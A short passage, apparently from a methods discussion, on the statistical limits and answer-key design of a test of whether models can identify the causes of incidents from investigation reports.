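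If coders were right on 80 per cent of 60 incidents, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, and halving it would take about 250 incidents. Many of the available investigations would concern vehicles, so a good result would not show that models can identify why a chatbot or a benefits system failed. Investigators can also be wrong, and outside experts may disagree with them about which cause mattered most, as Marc Green did with the NTSB. The answer key should record such disputes and either accept more than one cause or leave the disputed code out of the score.
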